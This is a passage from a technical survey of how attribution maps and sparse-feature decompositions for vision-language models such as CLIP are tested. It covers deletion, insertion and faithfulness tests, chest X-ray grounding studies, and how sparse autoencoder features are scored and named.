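In a deletion test, the researcher covers patches one after another, starting with the patch the map credits most, and records the score after each step. In an insertion test, he starts from a blank image and restores the patches in the same order. The usual summary is the area under the curve of scores. If f_k is the score after step k of n equal steps, the area is

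$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f_{k-1}+f_k}{2}$$

A faithful map should give a small area under the score curve for deletion and a large one for insertion. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches and a score of 0.8. If the map ranks the patch with the dog first, the scores as patches are deleted might be 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, for an area of 0.175. If it ranks that patch last, they might be 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, for an area of 0.625. Zhao and colleagues evaluated Grad-ECLIP with a single number that combines both tests over 100 steps.

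The weakness of testing explanations by removing pixels is that a model's score can collapse simply because the edited picture looks nothing like its training images. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) compared ten explanation methods with a map of random numbers on three transformers that classify images. For one photograph of a linnet, a small finch, removing 30% of the pixels lowered the classifier's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the order of removal came from a method built for transformers, from raw attention or from the random map. Over three image datasets, the random map often scored about as well as published methods on the standard tests, and better than some of them.

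The order in which pixels are removed also affects how attribution methods rank. Integrated gradients did best on three tests that remove the most important pixels first, and worst on a test that removes the least important first.

Wu and colleagues proposed a different test, which covers only a tenth of the image at a time. They sort the pixels by their value in the map, split them into ten groups, and replace one group with the image's mean colour while the other nine stay intact. Then they compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total in the map, s_i, has at least as large an effect on the classifier's confidence as the other group, with total s_j, the pair counts for the map, and otherwise against it:

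$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \pm\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

F lies between −1 and 1, and a random map should get about 0. On ImageNet, attention from the last layer scored 0.18. Multiplying it by its gradient raised this to 0.38, and also combining all layers, as the GAME method does, raised it to 0.46. Integrated gradients scored 0.16 and Grad-CAM 0.11. The scores depend on how many groups the image is divided into. GAME scored 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty. The test can also miss regions that matter. If the dog's pixels fall into three of the ten groups, covering any one group may leave enough of the dog for the classifier to recognise, and none of the three will seem to matter.

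### Searching for the map that scores best

A method can also use the tests themselves to build its maps. LIMA, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Less is More*, cuts an image into 49 regions of similar colour and ranks them by a greedy search. At each step it adds the region that most increases

$$20\,\cos(u_S, t) + 5\,\big(1 - \cos(u_{\bar S}, t)\big) + \text{two small terms}$$

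Here t is the caption's vector, u_S is the image vector when only the selected regions are visible, and u_S̄ is the image vector when only the others are. The small terms reward confident predictions and variety among the regions. The search also moves unhelpful regions to the end of the ranking in the same pass, which reduces model evaluations from about 2,500 to 1,660 per image.

Chen and colleagues compared LIMA with other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that a large CLIP model had classified correctly:

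| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.356 | 0.088 |
| RISE | 0.162 | 0.535 | 0.324 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.137 | 0.478 | 0.321 |
| LIMA | 0.093 | 0.744 | 0.333 |
| LIMA with regions from a segmentation model | 0.191 | 0.715 | 0.295 |

RISE runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the model's score on that copy. μFidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to sets of image parts and the drop in the model's score when those parts are blanked out.

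LIMA clearly beat Grad-ECLIP on deletion and insertion, but on each test photograph it optimises almost the same quantity that these tests measure. The first term of its objective is nearly the height of the insertion curve, and the second is nearly one minus the height of the deletion curve. On μFidelity, which the search does not target, LIMA's lead over Grad-ECLIP was only 0.012. On a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, LIMA scored lower on μFidelity than another masking method, 0.383 against 0.437. How the image is divided also matters, since LIMA did worse than Grad-ECLIP on deletion when it used regions from a segmentation model. LIMA is also slow, taking 8.8 seconds per image against 0.05 for Grad-ECLIP.

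CLIP gives a high score when it receives only the regions LIMA selects. Those regions are therefore sufficient for the score on a mostly blank image, but the score on the full photograph may have depended on something else. In one example, a competing method marked a clownfish, but the score of LanguageBind, another image-text model, did not rise as the fish was revealed. LIMA marked the fish and its surroundings, and the score rose. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a gap between human and machine recognition. The score may also have stayed low because a fish cut out against black is an unusual image.

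### Does the credit have the right sign?

A deletion test uses only the ranking of the patches, so it can miss a map that credits a patch for raising the score when the patch lowers it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) designed a check for this error in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. They take the input part x\* with the largest credit w(x\*), ignoring its sign, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

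$$\Delta C = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } x^*)$$

If w(x\*) is positive, ΔC should be positive too. A violation occurs when w(x\*) · ΔC is below zero. To make the results depend less on one kind of edit, the test averages over three ways of removing a part: deleting it from the sequence, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a neutral vector.

They applied nine explanation methods to models for six tasks, including questions about photographs. On VQA 2.0, a set of such questions, raw attention had the wrong sign in 40% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. Multiplying attention by its gradient reduced this to 6%, but using only the gradient's size gave 25%. Raw attention does badly partly because its weights are never negative, so it must fail whenever the most attended region counts against the answer. Older tests, which measure the effect of removing parts of the input,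 had not exposed this. On two of the question-answering models, raw attention had the wrong sign in about 40% of cases but did as well as or better than attention multiplied by its gradient on two of these tests.

The results also varied with the model. Integrated gradients had a violation rate of 4% on one model that answers questions about photographs and 23% on a convolutional text classifier. In an experiment with text classifiers, adding layers increased violations for almost every method.

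The violation test checks only one part of each input, so a map can pass even if the credit it assigns to the other parts is wrong. The problem with edited inputs also applies to this test. Still, passing it would be a reasonable minimum requirement for any map with red and blue areas.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed another check, this time changing the model instead of the picture. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back, and computed the maps again. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed because its maps still traced the object's edges after the upper layers were randomized. Plain gradients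 and Grad-CAM passed.

This check can rule a method out but can't show that it is faithful. A map of random numbers, redrawn each time, would pass because it changes completely. Attention rollout should also pass, because attention weights depend on learned matrices, even though its maps ignore the caption. So for image-text models, it also helps to change the caption and see whether the map changes.

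### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Researchers often skip interventions and instead compare a map with a human-drawn region. They may check whether the map's highest point falls inside the region, or measure the share of its total credit that does. These checks measure a map's plausibility, not its faithfulness.

This matters most in medicine, because a heat map over the right part of an X-ray may persuade a doctor to trust the answer. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) compares highlighted regions with radiologists' markings and also includes an intervention. It tests vision-language models on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. The models are two medical ones, MedGemma-4B (before and after extra fine-tuning) and LLaVA-RAD, and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps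 serve as controls.

On 637 X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, MedGemma's strongest attention had a coverage of 0.037 for the correct box, lower than the 0.042 to 0.052 for boxes that had been shifted, moved far away or resized. On 643 X-rays with outlines drawn pixel by pixel, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its credit inside the outline.

For the intervention, they covered each of the 256 squares of an X-ray in turn with grey and recorded how far the model's margin for its answer fell. They correlated these drops with the attention weights. A correlation near 1 would mean that the model attends most to the squares that matter most to its answer.

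| Model | Correlation of attention with covering effect | Attention inside the radiologist's box | Covering effect inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (coarser grid) | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

Qwen's attention looks the most sensible of the four, with a fifth of it inside the box, but little of the effect of covering squares came from inside it. By contrast, MedGemma's answers depended on the radiologist's region more than its attention map suggests. LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the X-ray 99.1% of the time, so there was little dependence on the image for a map to show.

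The correlations are small, and on a second dataset they were slightly positive for MedGemma, at 0.05 to 0.06. It is therefore safer to conclude that attention and the effect of covering squares are nearly unrelated than that they are opposed. Covering one small square at a time may also understate what matters, for the same reason as with the dog in three groups. Other maps did not help for MedGemma either, since rollout, attention times gradient, and integrated gradients all correlated negatively with the size of the effect of covering squares, between −0.18 and −0.28.

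Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan write that the classifiers passed all three, which would show that the tests are fair. However, they report classifier results only for the comparison with the outlines and, for DenseNet alone, an insertion test. Both classifiers' maps matched the outlines better than shuffled maps did, but DenseNet's map put 20.9% of its credit inside them, slightly less than the 21.4% for the best MedGemma map. In the insertion test, DenseNet's map beat a random one by 0.024, and the vision-language models' maps differed from random ones by at most 0.024 in either direction. The controls therefore only weakly support the claim that classifiers' maps are much better.

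They could not get attention maps from CheXagent, a chest X-ray model, so they covered the radiologist's box and compared the effect with covering a random region of the same size. The difference was 0.038 on one dataset, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.568 on the other. So the same model can depend on the radiologist's region in one hospital's images but not in another's.

### Keeping only the cases where the region mattered

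Low overlap with a radiologist's box can mean that the map is wrong or that the model used something outside the box. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, tried to remove this ambiguity. They turned annotated X-rays into questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and kept a question for a given model only if it passed three filters:

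1. The model answers correctly.
2. The answer flips when an image-editing model, RadEdit, removes the finding from inside the box.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit edits the area outside the box.

The result, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples across six open models, about half with direct answers and half with step-by-step reasoning. Xiong and colleagues converted each method's map to boxes and measured the overlap, which is the area shared with the radiologist's box divided by the area that either covers. These are some of the results for direct answers, in percent, on the three source datasets:

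| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Covering one square at a time | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

None of the 11 existing methods did well consistently. Of these, gradient-weighted attention had the highest overlap on two datasets, but its boxes contained nearly all of the radiologist's region and a lot outside it, as a box around the whole X-ray would.

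The conversion to boxes caused part of the low scores. Tuning the cut-off for each method and model doubled the average overlap of integrated gradients, from 13.2% to 26.4%, and raised that of covering squares from 20.4% to 25.8%. Both stayed well below the 37.9% of MedFocus, the method that Xiong and colleagues propose. MedFocus finds eleven anatomical regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, blacks out each region or a preset combination, and reports the one whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. ImaGenome supplied both the list of eleven regions and one of the three test sets, which may help explain MedFocus's large lead on that set, but MedFocus also came first on the other two.

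MedGround-Bench gives better evidence than overlap alone, because every sample has a region shown to affect the answer. But for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only 2.3% of the samples with direct answers passed its filters. The benchmark therefore measures how maps perform in the rare cases where the model depended on the region a radiologist would choose. Even in those cases, the model may have needed only one corner of that region, and a map that marks just that corner gets a low overlap score.

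### Showing the model one strip at a time

Covering a part of an image tests whether the part is necessary given everything else. *AnswerMap* (2026) tests whether a part is enough by itself. It cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical bands, gives each band to the model alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in that band. If the model's probability of "yes" is p_i for row i and q_j for column j, the map's value where they cross is

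$$M_{ij} = p_i\, q_j$$

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 runs of the model, whereas covering the 64 cells one by one takes 65, including one on the intact image. The method needs only the probabilities of the first word of the answer, so the researchers could also apply it to GPT-6-sol, a closed model, through its public interface.

To check the maps, researchers had the model point at the object and measured how often the map ranked that place above a random one. With Qwen3-VL-4B on a set of phrases that describe objects in photographs, this happened 82% of the time for AnswerMap, 65% for covering cells and 38% for attention, where chance is 50%. The map was flat for a blank image, and the rate fell to chance when they used another photograph's map.

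In the second check, they greyed out the eight highest cells, an eighth of the image, and counted how many correct answers changed. The questions came from TextVQA, which is about text in photographs:

| Region removed | Correct answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 |
| Covering cells one by one | 48.8 |
| GAME | 36.8 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 |
| Random region | 8.2 |

On three other models, the advantage over covering cells shrank to between 0.4 and 0.8 points, so on deletion the newer method mainly saves time.

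The pointing check is weaker evidence than the deletion check because it compares one of the model's outputs with another. A model may find a truck in a strip and point at it without having used that part of the picture to answer the original question. The product formula also creates false marks. If one truck is at the top left and another is at the bottom right, the top and bottom rows and the left and right columns all get a high probability, so the map also highlights the two empty corners.

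AnswerMap can help detect claims about objects that aren't in the picture. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is present, 223 of the model's 4,006 "yes" answers were wrong. The map's highest value was larger for a correct "yes" than for a wrong one 83% of the time. Covering the marked region changed 69.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 11.2% for a random region, so the marked region influenced the answer even when the object was absent.

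### Maps for absent objects

This matters for the maps that mark a dog when the caption says "cat", which Bilgiç and colleagues trace to the overlap between text vectors. Let V_A be the map for the object in the picture and V_B the map for an absent one. If a method computes its maps as a linear function g of the text vector, then

$$V_B = g(\cos\theta\; t_A + t_{rest}) = \cos\theta\; V_A + g(t_{rest})$$

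Here t_rest is the part of the absent object's text vector perpendicular to t_A. At the average cosine of 0.59, the map for an absent class includes 0.59 times the map for the object present, although the contribution from t_rest may cancel some of it. The smallest cosine among all pairs was 0.10, so every pair has some of this overlap. If the photograph shows a dog and a horse, the map for "sheep" includes a weighted sum of both their maps.

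The derivation is exact for the simplest activation maps, for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, and for LeGrad, which averages the gradients of the attention weights. It is only approximate for GAME and for maps from the attention of image generators, which pass through a softmax. Bilgiç and colleagues argue that the approximation is good because their repair changes the text vector only slightly. That is doubtful, because if two vectors have a cosine of 0.59, removing the direction of one from the other turns it by about 36 degrees.

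They also tested the prediction. An absent class's map marked more of the picture when the class's name was more similar to the name of the object shown, but the correlation was modest, from 0.18 for GAME to 0.35 for Grad-CAM. Similarity between the text vectors therefore accounts for only about 3% to 12% of the variation in marked area.

Such a map can still be faithful to the "cat" score, which contains the same shared part. If a dog photograph scores 0.30 for "dog", the shared direction adds 0.59 × 0.30 ≈ 0.18 to its score for "cat". Integrated gradients has to attribute that 0.18 to some pixels, and the dog's pixels are the right ones.

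Covering the dog and recomputing the "cat" score tests an individual case directly. If the score falls, the map correctly marked the dog.

A user may instead want to know why CLIP scored "dog" above "cat". A map computed from the difference t_dog − t_cat leaves out whatever the two names share and explains the score difference that determines CLIP's choice.

Bilgiç and colleagues' repair, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, works through its list of distractor words step by step. It repeatedly picks the word most similar to what is left of the caption's vector and removes everything that lies along the words chosen so far:

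$$r = t - D\,(D^\top D)^{-1} D^\top t$$

The columns of D are the vectors of the chosen words. The vector r, rescaled to length 1, replaces t in the calculation of the map. In the main experiments, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote 40 distractors for each class: 15 objects that look similar, 15 things that often appear in the same scene, and 10 broader or narrower terms. Words too close to the class must be left out of D, because removing a synonym would also remove the concept.

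They evaluated the repair on 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlines of the object, for nine combinations of map and model. For objects that were present, the average overlap rose from 48.2% to 51.6%. For absent objects, where the repair should lower it, the overlap barely changed, from 40.1% to 40.3%. A measure that pools both kinds of map, and rewards high values inside the outline and low values outside it, rose from 70.7% to 75.5%. The gain varied from 0.3 points for LeGrad on SigLIP to 15 points for attention times gradient on CLIP. So the repair made maps better at locating objects that were present, but by the overlap measure it did little to suppress maps for absent ones.

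In a study, 200 participants identified the class behind a map more accurately with the repair and trusted the repaired maps more. These results and the agreement with the outlines concern plausibility, and they don't show that the repaired map describes CLIP's computation better.

### What attribution cannot guarantee

Even careful testing cannot remove some limits on what a user can infer from the credits about how the model would behave if the input changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves such limits for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits add up to the change in score from a baseline, and linear if its credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their credits. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

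Two hypothetical models, C and D, have scores that depend only on the brightness x of one patch. Both give 0 for a black patch (x = 0) and 0.3 for the actual patch (x = 1). In model C the score rises steadily from 0 to 0.3. In model D it rises to 0.5 at x = 0.8 and then falls to 0.3. A complete method gives the patch a credit of 0.3 in both cases, so the credit doesn't show whether darkening the patch slightly would lower the score, as in model C, or raise it, as in model D.

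Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For families of models as flexible as neural networks, no rule based on complete and linear credits is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at determining whether a small change would raise or lower the score, whether the model relies on a spurious feature, or what change to the input would alter a decision.

The theorems cover the worst case, so a method may still do well on a particular model. They also don't change what the credit means. In both models, the patch accounts for 0.3 relative to black. Grad-CAM, rollout and GAME fall outside the theorems because their values don't add up to the score, but that gives them no guarantee.

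The paper recommends deciding on the question first, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, to test whether CLIP would still recognise the running dog without the beach, one can paste the dog onto a lawn, change the caption to "a dog running on a lawn", and compute the score.

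## How is an embedding broken down into sparse features?

The third researcher's list for the dog photograph ("dog" 0.22, "beach" 0.17 and so on) depends on an assumption about how CLIP stores information. It treats an embedding x as roughly a weighted sum of a few directions, each of which stands for something:

$$x \approx b + \sum_k a_k\, d_k$$

Here d_k is a direction of length 1, and a_k is its strength for this input. The strengths are never negative, and most are zero. The vector b is a constant, usually close to the average embedding. The directions form a dictionary, and a direction with its strengths is a sparse feature.

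*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* tests this assumption. The researchers pasted one picture into the top left quarter of a blank image and another into the bottom right, embedded the result with CLIP, and found the weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings that came closest to it. On ImageNet pictures the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, so CLIP roughly averages the two. But the cosine between the sum and the true embedding was only 0.76, so the sum accounts for about 58% (0.76²) of the embedding's squared length. Joined captions did better, with a cosine of 0.88. The assumption is a fair approximation for CLIP, but it leaves much of the embedding unexplained.

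A dictionary can contain more directions than the embedding has dimensions. In a space of 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be mutually perpendicular, but many more can be nearly perpendicular, since two random directions there typically have a cosine of about 0.04 (1/√768). Because they are not exactly perpendicular, each active direction slightly changes the readings of the others. If 10 random directions are active at strength 1, the reading for an absent one is off by roughly 0.1. If 500 are active, it is off by about 0.8, which makes it hard to tell whether a direction is present. So a model can store many concepts in few dimensions as long as each input uses only a few of the concepts. Researchers call this idea superposition. It would explain why single entries of a vector often respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an older image network, for example, reacted to both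 cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Two concepts in one vector

Recovering the strengths is harder than reading them off. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions, "beach" has the direction d₁ = (1, 0), and "dog" has the direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with half a unit of beach and one unit of dog has the embedding

$$x = 0.5\,d_1 + 1.0\,d_2 = (1.1,\ 0.8)$$

An encoder that takes inner products gives x · d₁ = 1.1 for "beach" and x · d₂ = 0.66 + 0.64 = 1.3 for "dog". Both values are too high because the directions overlap. The "dog" component alone adds 0.6 to the "beach" value.

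If the method keeps only the larger reading, it rebuilds the vector as 1.3 d₂ = (0.78, 1.04). Its squared length is 1.69, compared with 1.85 for the original, so the reconstruction captures 91% of the squared length but loses the beach completely. A decomposition can therefore score well on reconstruction and still miss one of the two concepts in the picture. Keeping both readings is no better, since 1.1 d₁ + 1.3 d₂ = (1.88, 1.04) badly overshoots the original vector.

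### A fixed vocabulary of words

SpLiCE builds its dictionary from words, so its directions don't need to be named afterward. The dictionary consists of CLIP's text embeddings for the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. SpLiCE removes near-duplicates (cosine similarity above 0.9) and phrases whose embedding is nearly the average of their two words' embeddings.

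Because of the modality gap, no positive mixture of word vectors would come near an image vector. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image vector from the image and the average word vector from each word, and rescales everything to length 1. If z is the resulting image vector and the columns of C are the word vectors, SpLiCE looks for the weights w that minimise

$$\|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0$$

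The penalty grows by the same amount for every unit of weight, so a word gets a weight of exactly zero if it would improve the fit by less than it would add to the penalty. Because the method solves for all the weights together, it also accounts for overlap between words. In the example above, with λ = 0.1, it gives "beach" a weight of 0.44 and "dog" 0.94, close to the true 0.5 and 1.0. At λ = 0.8, "beach" gets a weight of zero.

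The researchers banned negative weights because few concepts have a meaningful opposite. Although "night" might count as the opposite of "day", "tiger" has no opposite. They set λ so that each image gets between 5 and 20 words, partly because earlier studies found that people follow explanations best with fewer than 32 concepts.

To test how much the words preserve, they rebuilt each image vector from its list and used the rebuilt vector for zero-shot classification. With 20 to 35 words per image, accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10, a set of ten object classes, and fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a set of scenes. On VOC 2007 it fell from 92% to 83%. The rebuilt vectors were often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from random directions. The researchers attribute this to non-semantic content in CLIP's vectors, such as lighting. If so, the list describes only the part of the embedding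 that matters for choosing between class names.

The list of weights can also be edited. In an experiment on photographs of celebrities, researchers set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and rebuilt the vectors. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender went from 97% to 96%. The drop shows that those weights carried the information about glasses in the rebuilt vector. It doesn't show that "glasses" is a unit of CLIP's computation, because CLIP's own encoder never uses the list.

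### What each attention head contributes

A different route starts from the pieces that the network itself adds together. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, use the fact that each layer of a transformer adds its output to the class token's vector. Apart from a normalisation step that needs separate treatment, the image embedding is therefore a sum over layers l, attention heads h and patches i:

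$$u = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \text{(contributions from the other parts)}$$

Each c is the value vector that one head computes from one patch, multiplied by its attention weight and mapped into the space that images share with text. To find out which terms matter, the researchers replaced some of them with their average over many images. Replacing the terms from the small networks between the attention steps lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a large CLIP model only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing the same for all the attention layers except the last four also had little effect on accuracy. The direct contributions that distinguish one image from another therefore come mostly from the 64 heads in those last four layers.

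Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes each head in words. It takes the head's summed output for many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT, and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the dot product of every sentence's vector with the head's output for every image.
2. Choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. Remove that sentence's direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining sentences.

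Variation across images is the right criterion because a sentence that matches every image equally well doesn't help identify what the head distinguishes. For one head, the first five sentences described a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Other heads specialised in colours, counting or places.

With 60 sentences per head and everything else replaced by averages, accuracy was 72.77%, so the descriptions retain most of the information used for classification. But 60 sentences for each of 64 heads makes 3,840, far too many to read as an explanation of one photograph. TextSpan describes what a head does across a dataset, whereas SpLiCE describes a single image.

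The head labels also predict the effect of removing a head. Waterbirds is a test set of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and models tend to mistake waterbirds on land for landbirds. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads they had labelled as location heads with averages, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Some of this gain did not depend on the labels, since replacing ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five tries. On a larger model, accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 43.3%, though replacing random heads gave no gain.

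Gandelsman and colleagues measured only direct contributions. An early layer can have a large effect by changing the input to later heads, and this analysis would miss that effect. Some heads also had no clear role, which may mean that they have none, that the pool lacked the right sentence, or that several heads work together.

### Learning the dictionary

Both routes so far assume that the useful directions have short names in English. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the embeddings instead. It is a network with one hidden layer, usually wider than the embedding, and the common TopK version computes

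$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = D a + b$$

The encoder matrix E turns the centred embedding into one number per feature. After the ReLU, TopK keeps the K largest of these numbers and sets the rest to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix D, one per feature, form the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and b to minimise the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² over many embeddings, without labels. An older version has no TopK step and adds λ Σ a_k to the loss, the same penalty as in SpLiCE. Some features may stop firing during training, so many SAEs include an extra loss term to revive them.

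Because E and D are separate matrices, the encoder doesn't have to take plain inner products with the dictionary. For the beach and the dog, encoder rows of (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) recover the strengths 0.5 and 1.0 exactly. This works because there are only two directions in two dimensions. If we added a third feature with direction (0, 1), the same encoder would assign "dog" a strength of 1.25 in an input that contains only the third feature at strength 1. With more directions than dimensions, no single matrix multiplication can separate every combination of features, and ReLU and TopK only partly make up for this. SpLiCE searches for the best weights separately for each image, while an SAE estimates them in a single pass through its encoder.

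A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the directions are the right ones. If dogs in the training photographs usually appeared on beaches, with "dog" and "beach" in the same proportion as in our photograph, the SAE could learn the single direction (0.81, 0.59). It would then rebuild our photograph perfectly with one feature of strength 1.36, which is both sparser and more accurate than keeping "dog" alone. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) argues that sparsity pushes dictionary directions to be nearly perpendicular, and that each feature should therefore have one meaning. The first claim is plausible, but the second doesn't follow, because "dog on a beach" can be perpendicular to every other direction in the dictionary.

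### Does each feature stand for one thing?

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, propose a score for this. A feature is monosemantic if it responds to one concept. They embed a large set of images with a separate image model, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity s_nm of every pair. The feature's strengths, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, supply the weights ã_n, and the score is the weighted average similarity:

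$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose two koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to a photograph of a car. A feature with strengths of 1 and 0.8 on the koalas and 0.1 on the car scores 0.75. A feature with a strength of 1 on all three scores 0.37.

In one study, 71 participants compared pairs of features by looking at the 16 images that activated each feature most strongly and choosing the more focused set. The majority choice agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was about 56% when the two features' scores were within 0.1 of each other and above 90% when they differed most.

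Pach and colleagues then trained SAEs of different widths on CLIP's image embeddings, with K = 20. These are the results for a type called Matryoshka, which has to rebuild the embedding from a small first group of features alone, then from larger and larger groups:

| Features in the dictionary | Average score | Best score | Variance reconstructed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the 768 entries of the embedding) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |
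| 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 66.8 |
| 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 74.1 |
| 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | 77.6 |
| 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 78.2 |

Even an SAE no wider than the embedding improves the score, so the gain comes from sparsity and not only from extra width. The average score peaks when the SAE is four times as wide as the embedding and then falls, though the number of features above any given score keeps growing with width. Sparsity has a stronger effect than width, but the sparser SAEs with higher scores reconstruct less of the embedding. With K = 1, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE reconstructed 31.3% of the variance. With K = 50, the average score was 0.07 and it reconstructed 74.9%.

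Some of the contrast with the original entries comes from how the score works. An entry of a CLIP embedding has some value for every image, so after rescaling nearly every image gets a substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of random pairs. That average depends on the model used to measure similarity, so a score is meaningful only relative to its baseline. With CLIP in place of DINOv2, the original entries score 0.48 and the SAE features average 0.54 to 0.62. In *Line of Sight* (2025), human raters found both SAE features inside LLaVA-NeXT and the model's neurons highly interpretable, and rated the features only slightly higher. That difference is much smaller than the one between 0.01 and 0.16.

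The score also tends to be higher for features whose images look alike. A feature for "red things" that responds to fire engines, tomatoes and postboxes would score low even though it has a single meaning. A feature that fires on two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1, and such features may explain some of the perfect scores in very wide dictionaries.

### Where the names come from

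An SAE feature starts out as an unnamed column of a matrix. The most common way to name it is to find the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues automated this for an SAE with 131,072 features inside LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each feature, they took the five images with the highest average activation, blacked out the patches where the feature was inactive, and had a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, describe the common pattern. The larger model was allowed to give no description if it found no pattern. GPT-4o judged 89% of the names in one sample correct, but human experts accepted only 75% of the names in their sample.

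In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026), the naming model often confused what a feature responds to with what usually appears alongside it. It named one feature "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", though the feature seems to respond to the branches and the images that activated it most strongly happened to contain birds. The researchers examined the 300 features on which two naming methods disagreed most. When the naming model received whole images with the active regions highlighted, it gave an animal's name to 125 features that respond to backgrounds. Blacking out the inactive patches cut this to 23 for the image encoder of Gemma 3 and 19 for that of InternVL3. These 300 are the worst cases, so the rate over all features must be lower.

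Ferrando and colleagues instead name features without using example images. They give the vision-language model a blank white picture, add the feature's direction to every patch vector inside the image encoder, and ask the model to describe the picture. For the branch feature, the model described a dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. None of the 300 background features was given an animal's name by this method.

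However, the blank-image names did worse on another test, in which an image generator drew pictures from each name and the score was how often the feature responded more strongly to them than to random photographs. For Gemma 3, the blank-image names scored 67.5% and names from highlighted images scored 79.1%. Combining the two methods, by adding the direction while showing the strongest images, gave the best result, 83.8%. But the combined method still gave animal names to 116 of the 300 background features. The test doesn't detect this error, because a picture drawn from "bird perched on a branch" contains a branch, and the feature responds to it.

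Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, argue that blacking out the surroundings removes context that the naming model needs. They kept the black masks but added the question and answer that came with each image. A name passed their check if CLIP ranked it among the best matches, out of all the names, for the images it came from. Averaged over cut-offs from the top one to the top five, 65.8% of their names passed, compared with 24.6% for the method of Zhang and colleagues.

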